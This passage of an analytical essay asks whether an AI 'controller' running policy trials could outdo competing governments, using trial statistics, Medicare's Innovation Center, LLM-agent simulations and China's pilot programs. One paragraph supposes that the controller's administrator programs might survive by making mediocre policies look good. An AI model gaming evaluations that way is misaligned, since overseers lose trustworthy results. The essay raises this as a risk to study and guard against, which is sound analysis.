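A controller with good records could detect smaller effects than these. If data from before the trial predicted three-quarters of the variation between regions, the smallest detectable effects would be half as large, about 0.44 with 40 regions and 0.14 with 400. Using smaller regions would also help, because there could be more of them, but people, money and goods cross the borders of small regions more often, which makes spillovers worse. The Kenyan study had 653 villages, but according to Park, the $1.60 estimate is imprecise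 because those villages were in only 84 larger districts.

Whole institutions also have many parts. Suppose a constitution has ten yes-or-no features, such as elected judges, term limits and a second legislative chamber. There are then 2^10, or 1,024, possible constitutions, and a controller with 400 regions could not try each constitution even once.

Supporters of the controller have a good reply. The controller could use a factorial design, in which it assigns each feature separately by lottery instead of testing one constitution against another. About 200 of the 400 regions would then have elected judges, and the regions with and without them would have a similar mix of the other nine features. The controller could therefore use all 400 regions to estimate the average effect of each feature, such as elected judges or term limits, and could detect effects of about 0.28 standard deviations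 or more. If it instead split the regions into ten separate trials of 40, it could detect only effects of about 0.89 standard deviations or more.

This works well if the features act independently, but they may not. Elected judges might improve a region with a free press by 0.4 standard deviations and harm a region without one by the same amount. Their average effect across both kinds of region would be zero, and a controller that looked only at averages would conclude that it doesn't matter how regions choose judges.

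To find such an interaction, the controller has to compare four groups of 100 regions instead of two groups of 200, which doubles the standard error. This raises the smallest detectable interaction between two features to about 0.56. The controller would probably detect the example's gap of 0.8, but it would need 1,600 regions to detect an interaction of 0.28. Ten features also form 45 pairs, so about two would look significant by chance even if no features interacted. They form 120 sets of three, and the smallest detectable interaction among three features is about 1.1.

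The controller could reduce the problem by testing in stages, dropping features that seem useless and studying the rest more closely. This makes sense if most interactions between features are small, but the first stage may eliminate a feature that helps only in combination with two others. Comparing rival governments doesn't solve this problem either, since there are only about 200 countries and nobody assigned their constitutions at random. But a few of their combinations have already lasted for generations.

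### A central experimenter whose goals Congress chose

The US Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation (the Innovation Center) is an example of a central experimenter. Congress created it in 2010 to test new ways of paying for and delivering health care, mostly in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. It receives $10 billion per decade. It calls each test a "model".

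The law sets the center's goals. It may expand a model nationally only if the model is expected to cut spending without lowering quality, or raise quality without adding to spending. The expansion must not reduce anyone's benefits. The center is part of the agency that runs Medicare, and that agency's chief actuary must first certify that the expansion won't increase spending. According to GAO, the actuary's office approves an expansion only if it sees a 90% to 95% likelihood of savings.

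By January 2025, the center had tested 70 models and expanded four. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, reviewed the center's first decade and found published evaluations of 49 models, six of which had produced statistically significant savings (CBO 2023). If none of the 49 had any effect, about one would have appeared to save money by chance, so some of the six did save money. But the center spent $7.9 billion to save $2.6 billion on health care, a net cost of $5.4 billion (figures are rounded).

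CBO's earlier method predicted a net saving of $2.8 billion for the same years, and as late as 2016 CBO forecast savings of about $34 billion over the following decade. It now expects the center to cost a net $1.3 billion from 2021 to 2030, although savings from the expanded models should grow over time.

Central experiments can be useful despite these disappointing results, because most new ideas don't work and it is better to find that out before adopting them nationally. The tests also corrected the forecasts of well-informed experts. Some of the center's difficulties came from limits that a controller would not have. Nearly all the models were voluntary, so health care providers could join those they expected to profit from and leave when they lost money. In 18 completed models, between 0% and 78% of the participating organizations dropped out. Of the four models that were expanded, the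 only compulsory one tied payments for home health care to performance and saved $949 million in five years.

Some providers took part in several models with conflicting incentives, and as new payment schemes multiplied, evaluators struggled to find providers unaffected by any of them. A controller running thousands of trials would have the same trouble unless it assigned them all by lottery. The center's diabetes prevention program saved $2,650 per person in the first 15 months of testing, but CBO reports that the national version has shown no evidence of savings.

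More recent results are better. *Innovation Insights*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports that a payment model for hip and knee replacements saved $112.7 million from 2021 to 2023, and that another model, which connected patients with help for problems such as unstable housing, saved over $200 million. CMS also announced a program of rapid randomized trials in November 2025.

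The largest recent savings figure comes from a permanent Medicare program that absorbed parts of one of the four successful models and rewards groups of doctors and hospitals for keeping costs down. *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the program saved Medicare $2.5 billion in 2025. Annual figures like this usually compare a group's spending with a target that the agency sets. CBO gives much more weight to comparisons with similar patients outside the program, because a group can beat its target and still cost more than if it had never formed. Studies that made such comparisons for the program's early years generally found small savings.

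The law allows the center to expand a model for improving care, but the center has not expanded any model mainly for that reason. GAO reports that the models of the first decade aimed mainly to cut spending, and that evaluators usually judged quality from billing records, which contain little about patients' experience. Officials have since decided to set goals for quality earlier and to ask more patients about their care.

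## Can simulated societies stand in for real ones?

Testing all 1,024 constitutions on real people would require more regions than most societies have, and a school reform can take 40 years to show its main effects. A simulation might avoid both problems. The controller could simulate a century under each constitution as many times as needed, and no real person would have to live under the bad ones.

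Researchers have simulated traffic, epidemics and economies for decades, but they used to write a rule for everything a simulated person did. Now they can use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to play the people. Each simulated person, called an agent, is a language model with a description of somebody. The model takes the person's situation as input and generates what that person would do or say next.

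### How to build a simulated society

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social media platform so that a company can test its rules before applying them to real users.

1. They gave each agent a profile. From the posts and account data of real Twitter users in 2020, they inferred each user's likely social or professional role, interests, writing style and habits, such as how often the user replied to others.
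2. They trained a small language model on records of what real users had done in response to events. They then trained it further to prefer the real user's action to alternatives that the model had produced.
3. They let the agents interact in rounds. In each round, an agent reads posts, updates its memory and can post, reply, like, follow or unfollow someone, or do nothing.
4. They added the platform's rules. One rule decides which posts each agent sees, and another sets the chance that an agent's posts reach anybody.
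5. They measured the results. A language model classified each agent's opinion on an issue as −1, 0 or 1, and separate software scored how toxic the replies were.

To find out what a rule does, researchers change only that rule and run the simulation again. The agents' behavior is partly random, so researchers run each version many times and compare the averages.

PolicySim can also search for better rules. Huang and colleagues wanted agents who disagreed to talk to one another politely, so they scored each recommended post roughly as

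(difference in opinion ÷ 2) × engagement × civility.

Two agents with opinions of 1 and −1 differ by 2, so the first term is 1. If they agree, the term is 0 and so is the post's score. A learning algorithm then recommended more of whatever scored well, while still trying options it had little data on. The share of interactions between agents who disagreed rose from 4% to 56%, and toxicity fell by about 30%. In another test, limiting whose posts got through cut the share of misinformed agents from 40% to 24%.

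The first test concerned anti-abortion legislation. Under the new recommendations, the agents' average opinion also moved toward supporting such laws, from about 0.01 to 0.38. The score did not reward or penalize a shift in either direction, so a search based only on the score would ignore this side effect, though many people would want to know about it before adopting the rule.

Huang and colleagues mainly checked whether the agents resembled real users. The agents chose the same action as the real user 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the same language model without the extra training and 36.1% for a random baseline. The researchers also gave the agents news from the weeks after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Average opinion fell quickly and then recovered, which matched the expected course of public opinion. But the figures for the new rules come entirely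 from the simulation, so they don't show that the rules would work on a real platform.

### Lifelike answers, wrong effects

A simulation can resemble people closely and still be wrong about a policy's effect. Suppose a campaign raises the share of people who recycle from 50% to 55%. A simulation that gives 50% both with and without the campaign is off by at most 5 points, but it shows no effect. Another gives 65% without the campaign and 70% with it, so it gets the effect right despite being off by 15 points both times. Someone who chose the more lifelike simulation would therefore choose the one that is wrong about the campaign.

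Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this happens in practice. They had three language models answer as each participant in an experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing people's views and behavior on climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models' answers were almost as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple regressions. But their estimates of the effects were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The estimates were barely more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more lifelike (the rank correlation was 0.10, where 1 would be perfect agreement). When Li and Ji chose the instructions that made the answers most lifelike, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight cases out of nine.

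The models were worse at predicting what people would do than what they would think. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action (0.11). Among the simulated ones, the correlation was 0.39 or higher, so the models overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs.

Li and Ji tested small, older models. Newer ones may do much better, but their predicted effects would still need to be checked directly. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains why training on ordinary behavior may not be enough. Training a model only on how users behave under one set of rules does little to teach it what a change would do. It needs data from people who experienced the change and people who didn't, labeled by group.

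Even the resemblance between simulated and real people is imperfect. Researchers once interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents reproduced the people's answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, according to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a newer study in which such "digital twins" failed to match the views of the people they were modeled on. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report from the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A controller that relied on simulated respondents might expect too much conflict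 between groups and overlook disagreement within them.

### Predicting the results of real experiments

A more convincing test compares a model's predictions of experimental effects with the measured effects. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* for 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants and 476 effects. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans, with and without each treatment, and used the difference between the answers as the predicted effect. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as that for human forecasters. Because GPT-4 could have memorized published results, they separately checked experiments that were unpublished and could not have been in its training data, and found a correlation of 0.90.

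*Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026. In a commentary, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the model's predicted effects were about twice the real ones. Predictions can be too large and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three policies have effects of 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with them. A controller could use such predictions to choose the best of the three policies, but not to decide whether that policy was worth its cost. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

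The strongest recent evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomized trials. Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended, which left 862 effects from 21 papers for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers.

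We can compare that accuracy with that of a small trial, whose standard error is again about 2/√N, where N is now the number of people. The trial's mean squared error is therefore about 4/N. For the 19 of 21 papers where Vivalt could correct for chance variation in the published results, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145, which equals 4/N when N ≈ 276. The forecasts were therefore about as accurate as real trials with 276 people each, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The simple guess was about as accurate as trials with 124 people each.

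Vivalt also checked whether the results had leaked into the models' training data. The models reported remembering some results from papers that Vivalt had already excluded because earlier versions were public, but none from the papers in the sample. Their predictions still beat the simple guess after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones they had predicted best. The newer models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Their ranges meant to contain the true result 80% of the time did so between 75% and 83% of the time.

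This is good evidence that a controller could screen many ordinary policies without trying them. But the sample favors studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to predict, and nobody runs randomized trials of constitutions. Astra also made its numerical predictions by reading plans, not by simulating a society.

Models seem to have more trouble with interactions, where one policy's effect depends on another. *The AI interviewer* describes a study that reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. It also reports that *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) achieved about 78% accuracy on 276 cases from field experiments, which take place in ordinary life instead of a survey or laboratory. The weakness with interactions is a problem for a controller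 because real trials also need a great many regions to detect them.

### When formatting changes the outcome

Agents in a simulated society respond to one another, so small errors can grow. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the results depend on choices that researchers might consider trivial.

Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. They gave every agent the same description, of a strategic person who wants as many points as possible, and changed only its format. When they turned the description from a paragraph into a bulleted list, agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less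 often. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

More runs would not have revealed the problem. Ye and colleagues ran each version 30 times, enough to average out most of the random variation. A researcher who used only paragraphs would have kept finding high cooperation, with no sign that lists would just as reliably produce the opposite result.

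Other choices mattered less. Presenting the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative, while changing how they saw the history of earlier rounds had little effect. In a second simulation, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network. When the network started with slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. Ye and colleagues don't count this as a flaw, because real networks differ in the same way and the difference might matter there too, whereas a bulleted list corresponds to nothing in society.

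They recommend that researchers vary such choices before drawing conclusions, with the most demanding checks for claims about policy. Surveys and laboratory experiments are also sensitive to design choices, and scientists have developed ways to deal with that. A controller would have plenty of computing power to test every policy with many formats and models, and it could trust only the conclusions that held up. This would remove many accidental results, but those conclusions could still be wrong if all the models shared a mistaken assumption about people.

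### Checking a policy that nobody tried

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, raise a problem that more computing power would not solve. Nobody can score a policy simulation the way a forecaster checks a forecast against the next day's weather, because the outcome of the choice the government didn't make never occurs.

Vivalt could score forecasts because randomized trials include a comparison group, which a policy that covers everyone lacks. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tests predictions about five rule changes that affected the whole fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social platform. To determine the correct answers, it uses data from before each change to estimate what would have happened without the change, and counts a difference of more than 20% as an increase or decrease. This approach is sensible, but it checks one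 model's predictions against another model's estimate.

Because validating a simulation is so hard, it matters who does it. Luo and colleagues argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they would benefit from a particular result. They also want the people a simulation represents to help choose its scenarios and the outcomes it measures, and to have a formal way to contest its results. Those people may notice false assumptions that engineers miss. Historical data can't always settle such disputes, because records of how a mistreated group behaved partly reflect the mistreatment.

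A single controller would commission every simulation and make the final decision on whether it was valid. Luo and colleagues also warn that simulations can make a conflict over values look like a technical question. The size of a welfare payment depends partly on what citizens think they owe one another, and forecasting the payment's effects on employment doesn't settle that question. An accurate simulation could be dangerous too, because a government could use the same model of immigrants' behavior to improve services for them or to find the most effective way of driving them out.

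### A planner that always won

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) seems to bear directly on whether a central authority can outperform competition, although it compared a planner with markets, not with rival governments. It simulated a central planner and two kinds of market in the same artificial economies, each with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The firms followed simple formulas and did not use language models.

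The planner calculated how much each sector should produce to supply both consumers and the other sectors. Suppose consumers want 100 tons of steel and no coal. Making a ton of steel takes 0.2 tons of coal, and mining a ton of coal takes 0.1 tons of steel. The economy has to produce about 102 tons of steel and 20 tons of coal. For many sectors, the formula is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where x is total production, I is the identity matrix, A lists what each sector needs from the others per unit of output, and d lists what consumers want. The planner's estimates of demand were off by about 3% on average.

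In both markets, firms produced more when they expected higher profits, and prices rose where demand exceeded supply. The improved market also had smoother prices and larger reserves. A scoring program combined 11 kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption, violations of rights and pollution. Across ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.102, compared with 0.307 for the ordinary market and 0.268 for the improved market.

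The planner won again in five more economies, under every weighting of the 11 losses that Fernández Salguero tried, against a program that searched for conditions in which the planner would fail, and in 100 additional economies. On their own, these results could make the case for planning look overwhelming.

Fernández Salguero then looked at how the program worked, and found that it had given the planner several advantages:

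- The program assigned each firm to a sector at random, and no firm could move. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7%, had no firm at all. The planner could produce in every sector.
- The planner had a rule for protecting essential goods, and the scoring program penalized shortages of those goods. The markets had no such rule.
- The program set the planner's rights violations to zero, whatever the planner did. The search for conditions in which the planner would fail could therefore never find a case where it abused anyone.
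- The planner knew the full table of what each sector needed from the others. Firms didn't use the table.
- The scoring program compared the planner's total production with consumers' demand. In the steel example, it would count all 102 tons as available to consumers, although the mines had used 2 of them.

One simplification helped the markets by letting firms produce without buying materials. But the net effect of the simplifications strongly favored the planner, and Fernández Salguero concludes that the result does not show that planning works better in reality. Nobody knows which system would win in a fairer version, which would let firms enter empty sectors, make the planner and the firms depend on the same materials, and calculate rights violations from what each system did to people.

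The 100 extra economies didn't help because they all came from the same program, with the same missing firms. A controller could make this mistake on a much larger scale. If it assumed that its own rule never violated anyone's rights, even a billion simulations would all contain that assumption. Fernández Salguero found the errors by reading the program and asking whether its rules were fair.

### What can a simulation discover?

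The planner's victory illustrates a deeper argument against simulation. A simulation only computes the consequences of what its makers put into it, but competition, as Hayek described it, reveals facts that nobody knew. In the planner's economies, neither the firms nor the planner could invent a product. Innovation appeared only as a penalty calculated from a formula, so the simulation could not have shown which system discovers more.

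Taken literally, though, the argument would also mean that mathematicians discover nothing new, since theorems follow from assumptions that people already accept, even when finding them takes centuries. Fernández Salguero's empty sectors are a small example of a consequence that was hard to see in advance. With 140 firms spread at random over 150 sectors, the expected number of empty ones is 150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 59. This followed from the program's rules, but only an audit revealed it. Similarly, a simulation of a new tax might reveal a loophole that the tax's drafters had created unknowingly.

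Language models also start with far more knowledge than their makers deliberately gave them. They learn from the writing of millions of people, so they can combine facts that no single person knew. Vivalt's results are hard to explain without this ability, since the models predicted effects that were not in their training data.

A controller could also correct its simulations with new evidence. It might simulate 10,000 policies, try the most promising 50 on real people, retrain its models on the results and repeat. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The training made their best model's predictions match people's responses 36% better in studies that were not in the training data.

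If the controller chose the 50 policies only by their average forecasts, it would rarely try anything strange. It could instead favor policies that might turn out very well, even if they probably won't. Vivalt found that selecting the top tenth of treatments by the optimistic end of the forecast, instead of the average, would change 21% to 40% of the selections. Some of the new selections would be poor choices, because a wide forecast can also mean that the trial itself would be imprecise.

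van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider it unreliable to replace people with simulated ones, and propose using a model's predictions inside real experiments. A researcher could predict each participant's outcome before the trial and then study how far the real outcomes depart from the predictions. If the predictions are good, the trial can detect smaller effects. If they are bad, random assignment still protects the comparison.

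These methods make real trials more productive, but the new facts still come from people who experienced the policy. The methods also depend on policies continuing to differ from place to place. A controller that adopted the best policy everywhere would gradually lose the data it needed to predict what the alternatives would do.

Even a very good simulation would miss some facts. Suppose the controller considered replacing all courts with an AI judge that settled any dispute within a minute. A simulation might estimate the savings fairly well, but it would be much less reliable at predicting whether people would file ten times as many complaints, whether losers would obey rulings they could not appeal, or what businesses would form to exploit patterns in its rulings. After 20 years, people might have stopped settling quarrels among themselves, or might want something different from a court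 than they do now. Simulated agents would produce answers to all these questions, but the answers would be based on the writings of people who had lived with human judges.

Rival governments would not know the answers either until one of them tried the AI judge. A controller could find out the same way, by letting one region live with the judge for 20 years, but it would then be relying on real local variation rather than simulation.

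## What has China's record of central policy experiments shown?

Since 1980, the Chinese government has tested hundreds of policies in selected provinces, cities and counties before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. This is the largest case of one authority experimenting on its own territory. The Communist Party appoints and promotes officials, from provincial governors to township chiefs, so Beijing can start or end a trial in any region and overrule the officials running it.

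### From pilot site to national policy

Chinese officials call the method "from point to surface". Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, describe the usual steps. A ministry publishes guidelines for a trial and chooses the sites, typically by naming provinces whose governments then pick cities or counties. In about 40% of trials, local governments can volunteer. Each site writes its own plan for carrying out the policy. If the results look good, the ministry adds sites in further waves, promotes some of them as models and finally issues a document that makes the policy national. If a trial fails, officials seldom cancel it and instead stop adding sites.

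In 2011, for example, the government chose five cities and two provinces to try emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit carbon. It extended the policy to the whole country in 2021. Fourteen provinces began trying insurance against agricultural catastrophes in 2017, but the government did not extend that policy further.

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called this "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials look for new ways to solve a problem, while the center decides which of their ideas to protect, spread or drop. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), he concluded that the method worked well in sectors where political elites could benefit from new private and international business, but largely failed to provide social goods. He thought providing those would require strict enforcement by the center and active supervision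 by society. A controller could supply the enforcement, but it is harder to see how society could supervise if nobody can overrule the controller.

Chinese officials ran some trials partly to overcome opposition. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann, 2008) describes how a series of trials helped reformers overcome the powerful defenders of state-owned companies. Wang and Yang found that in 31% of experiments, the government had published a timetable for national adoption before the trial began. About 62% of those policies became national, compared with 36% of the others. A controller would not need trials to defeat its opponents, so it could use more of its trials for learning.

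### Why similar regions make trials cheap

How easily a government can run a small trial depends on how it divides its work. *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2005) compares two ways of dividing it. An M-form, or multidivisional, organization has similar units that each do a bit of everything, like the Chevrolet and Oldsmobile divisions of General Motors in the 1930s. A U-form, or unitary, organization has specialized departments, like sales and manufacturing at Ford in the 1920s. Before reform, China's planned economy was closer to the M-form, with fairly self-contained regions, while the Soviet Union's was closer to the U-form, with national ministries for each industry. Qian and colleagues think this helps explain why China could reform by experiment while Russia changed everything at once.

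The model has two regions and two tasks that must fit together, such as closing loss-making factories and paying benefits to the laid-off workers. In the M-form, each region's governor handles both tasks and can fix a mismatch locally. In the U-form, a factory ministry and a benefits ministry report separately to the central government, which has to coordinate the two tasks. If each report is accurate with probability λ, both are accurate with probability λ². When λ is 0.9, a reform with a 50% chance of being a good idea succeeds only about 40% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.9² ≈ 0.4.

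An M-form government can try the reform in one region while the other keeps the old system. A U-form ministry that tries a reform alone changes its half of the system in both regions. The new factory rules then have to work with the old benefits everywhere, and if they succeed, someone has to fit them to the new benefits later. Qian and colleagues prove that in their model a U-form organization never gains by starting small in this way.

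Trying a reform in one place first limits the damage if it fails, as in the earlier example of a center with two identical regions. It also reduces preparation. Suppose a country has 30 regions and a reform has a 20% chance of working. Introducing it everywhere means preparing officials in all 30 regions. Trying it in one region and extending it only if it works means preparing officials in 1 + 0.2 × 29 = 6.8 regions on average. But if the reform works, the other 29 regions benefit later than if it had been introduced everywhere at once.

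In the model with two regions, a small trial is better than a full one whenever the chance of success is below

p* = (C + Rs) / (δC + 2Rs).

C is the cost of preparing both regions, and R is the total gain per period across both regions if the reform succeeds. δ is the weight on the next period's results, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how well the regions' methods still fit each other during the change. With C = 1, R = 2, δ = 0.9 and s = 1, the threshold is about 61%. The threshold is always above 50%, so an M-form government should start small with any reform that is more likely to fail than to succeed.

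The U-form, however, avoids duplicating work and makes it easier for regions to share methods, so it does better with reforms that will probably succeed. It would also suit an AI better than it suits people, because AI administrators might pass information to one another almost perfectly. But even with perfect communication (λ = 1), the M-form does better with reforms that are unlikely to succeed. With the same numbers as before, these are reforms with a chance of success between about 8% and 41%.

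A U-form government could also have every ministry change its rules in the same region. Qian and colleagues consider this unrealistic, partly because top officials would have to run the old system while coordinating the new one. An AI might have enough attention to do both.

Under the model, a controller therefore has a reason, though a weaker one than a human government has, to divide its territory into similar regions with their own courts, schools and budgets. A single AI system for all courts and another for all schools would be more efficient day to day but would make unusual ideas harder to test. China provides some evidence for this. Wang and Yang found that ministries ran significantly fewer experiments when they took direct control of their local offices, which moved them toward the U-form.

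Qian and colleagues deliberately left incentives out of their model. Everyone in it works toward the same goal, as a controller's obedient AI administrators might, whereas Chinese officials had their own careers to consider.

### Better-looking results than the policies deserved

Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 experiments, started by 98 central ministries and commissions. The average experiment lasted a little over two years, and about 54% became national policies. Wang and Yang report three problems: most trials took place in favorable sites, officials made special efforts during them, and the central government did not fully allow for either when it judged the results. All three appear in the working paper, which has the figures, and in the abstract of the later version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Wang and Yang,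 2025).

Test sites were richer than other places in 80.7% of the experiments, although the agency that coordinates many of them says that sites should be "fairly representative" of the country. Random selection would have produced richer sites in roughly half. The income difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of the experiments, compared with about a tenth expected by chance. The bias was stronger when the government had not already set a timetable for national adoption, which is when it had the most to learn.

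Wang and Yang traced nearly half of the bias to officials' incentives. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3% higher probability of promotion, but taking part in a failed one was not. City leaders with better promotion prospects joined more experiments. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned that province 28.8% more experiments. The central government also avoided places with recent protests.

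A government can have good reasons to test a policy in rich places. Their administrators may be more capable, and the government may want to benefit from the policy while testing it. Wang and Yang simulated the choices of a government with these motives and found that it would rarely favor rich places, and never as strongly as many real experiments did.

Once a trial began, local governments spent almost 5% more on the policy area it concerned, and ambitious officials increased spending the most. When a policy became national, the places that had not been in the trial did not increase their spending, so the trial had tested the policy with extra money that the national rollout lacked.

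Wang and Yang tested whether Beijing allowed for such advantages by looking for sites that were simply lucky. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for development. When national interest rates change, so does demand for land, and counties whose terrain is easy to build on gain or lose more than hilly ones. Such a windfall has nothing to do with whether a new farm insurance policy, for example, is any good. Yet if a windfall doubled a site's land revenue in a given year, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

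A similar comparison used trials in which the official in charge left midway. When the successor's promotion prospects were one standard deviation better than the predecessor's, the policy was 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national. The policy was the same, but the new official presumably tried harder to make it look good.

About half of all policies go national anyway, so these shifts are fairly small and luck did not decide most cases. But Wang and Yang estimate that policies' effects on local economic growth were 74% smaller outside the trial sites. If a policy appeared to add 1 percentage point to growth during its trial, other places could expect about 0.26 of a point. Places that resembled the sites gained more, and since the sites were mostly rich, the system tended to select policies that suited rich regions.

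One long experiment shows how extending a trial to a wider range of places can correct misleading early results. From the early 2000s, Beijing let some counties deal directly with their provincial governments on budgets, bypassing the cities above them. The first counties were much richer than average, and rich counties benefited, so the government could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion if it had stopped after the first waves. Later waves included poorer counties, whose economies did worse under the reform. Wang and Yang calculate that the average effect across the whole country would have been about zero. The experiment eventually covered 1,246 counties, and it ended in 2015 without becoming national policy.

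This evidence does not show that China would have done better without experiments, because a biased trial may still expose a disastrous policy. Wang and Yang did not compare China's system with one that adopts policies nationally without trials.

### Which faults would an AI controller inherit?

AI administrators with no careers would have no reason to volunteer for trials to win promotion, or to move money to impress a superior. The controller could also fix each site's budget in advance. If ambition and favoritism explain nearly half of the bias in China's choice of sites, removing them would greatly reduce that bias.

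The controller could accidentally recreate the same incentive if it kept the administrator programs whose trials succeeded and replaced the others. Some programs would survive by making mediocre policies look good rather than by finding good ones, and after enough rounds the controller might have many such programs. To avoid this, it would have to judge administrators by how honestly they ran a trial, which is harder to measure than the result.

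Ambition also did some good in China. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents. Because officials often move between cities, the researchers could separate an official's influence from that of the place. In a 2026 summary of the study, Luo and colleagues report that differences between officials explained five times as much of the variation in policy innovation as differences between places. When the politician who started a policy left, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40%. Administrators without ambition would not promote their ideas in this way, so the controller would need another source of new ideas and another way to get them noticed.

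A controller could easily choose trial sites by lottery, which would prevent the bias toward rich sites. But Beijing did not follow its own rule in favor of representative sites, partly to avoid unrest, and a controller could have the same motive. If the controller left regions prone to unrest out of every trial, it would learn little about how a policy works among the people most likely to resist it.

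Even if administrators were obedient, residents might behave differently because they knew a trial was under way. The controller could reduce this problem by running so many trials that being in one became ordinary, or by not telling people, though secrecy has obvious problems.

The misreading of results looks like the easiest fault to correct. Wang and Yang detected it using land records, interest rates and the careers of officials. An AI controller would have all of that data and could make the same adjustments before each decision. The bias toward rich sites fell modestly over the four decades, so the central government may have been learning even without one.

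But such adjustments correct only for advantages that somebody thinks to look for. Land windfalls were not an obvious one, and the two economists who checked for them worked at American universities, where their jobs did not depend on China's central government.

### China could look abroad

China could always learn from other governments as well as from its own experiments. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in late 1978, shortly before the Party began its economic reforms, and saw how far ahead they were. Shenzhen, the most famous of China's experimental zones, borders Hong Kong. It held the country's first auction of land-use rights in 1987, after officials studied how Hong Kong leased public land. When China began testing emissions trading in 2011, the European Union had been running its own market for six years.

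Other countries also put pressure on China. In the late 1970s, tens of thousands of people fled from Guangdong province to Hong Kong, and the province's leaders asked Beijing for more freedom to trade. Defenders of competition between governments have this kind of exit in mind. In Heilmann's account of the state-owned companies, two decades of trials helped prepare for reform, but the decisive changes came only with the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s and the negotiations over joining the World Trade Organization.

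China could learn things from foreign examples that it could not learn from its own trials. Before 1978, every Chinese region had a planned economy, so comparing Guangdong with Hong Kong revealed far more about the harm done by planning than comparing two Chinese regions would have.

However, a government won't necessarily learn from other countries. The Communist Party had used its point-to-surface method since the land reforms of the 1940s, and Hong Kong and Japan were just as close in 1958 as they were later. Yet that year, during the Great Leap Forward, the Party put nearly all farmers into communes within months, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Wang and Yang note that trials in those early years usually spread a model that the leaders had already chosen, and that they became a way of finding new solutions only after 1978.

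A controller of one country could still learn from other countries, as China did, but a controller of the whole world would have only historical records of other governments. Those records cover thousands of years and hundreds of states, so it would start with far more knowledge than Deng had. But China was catching up, and could copy policies that richer places had already tested. Once a world controller had used the best ideas in the records, it would have no more advanced society to copy. If its whole society had gone wrong in the same way, it would also have no better-off neighbor to compare itself with.

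### Reforms that Beijing did not order

China was also less centralized than the official trials suggest. Wang and Yang could count only experiments that the central government had endorsed. *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2025) traced where 25 major reforms began, using more than 4,800 volumes of local chronicles that recorded 1.8 million events from 1976 to 2005. Many reforms started in the counties without Beijing's approval, and some in defiance of its explicit orders. The best-known example is the return from collective to family farming in the late 1970s.

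The counties that started such reforms tended to be far from railways. Population, education and output per person did not predict which counties went first. Members of the Party's top committee also visited the early reformers less often before and during the reforms, which suggests that these counties could take risks because Beijing was not watching closely. A controller that could see everything would have no loosely watched counties like these unless it deliberately left some alone.

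Chen and colleagues found that the spread of locally started reforms was associated with faster productivity growth, while centrally sponsored reforms were associated mainly with more investment. This doesn't prove that local reforms were better. Reforms that spread without orders may do so because people can already see them working, and the central government may take on harder problems.

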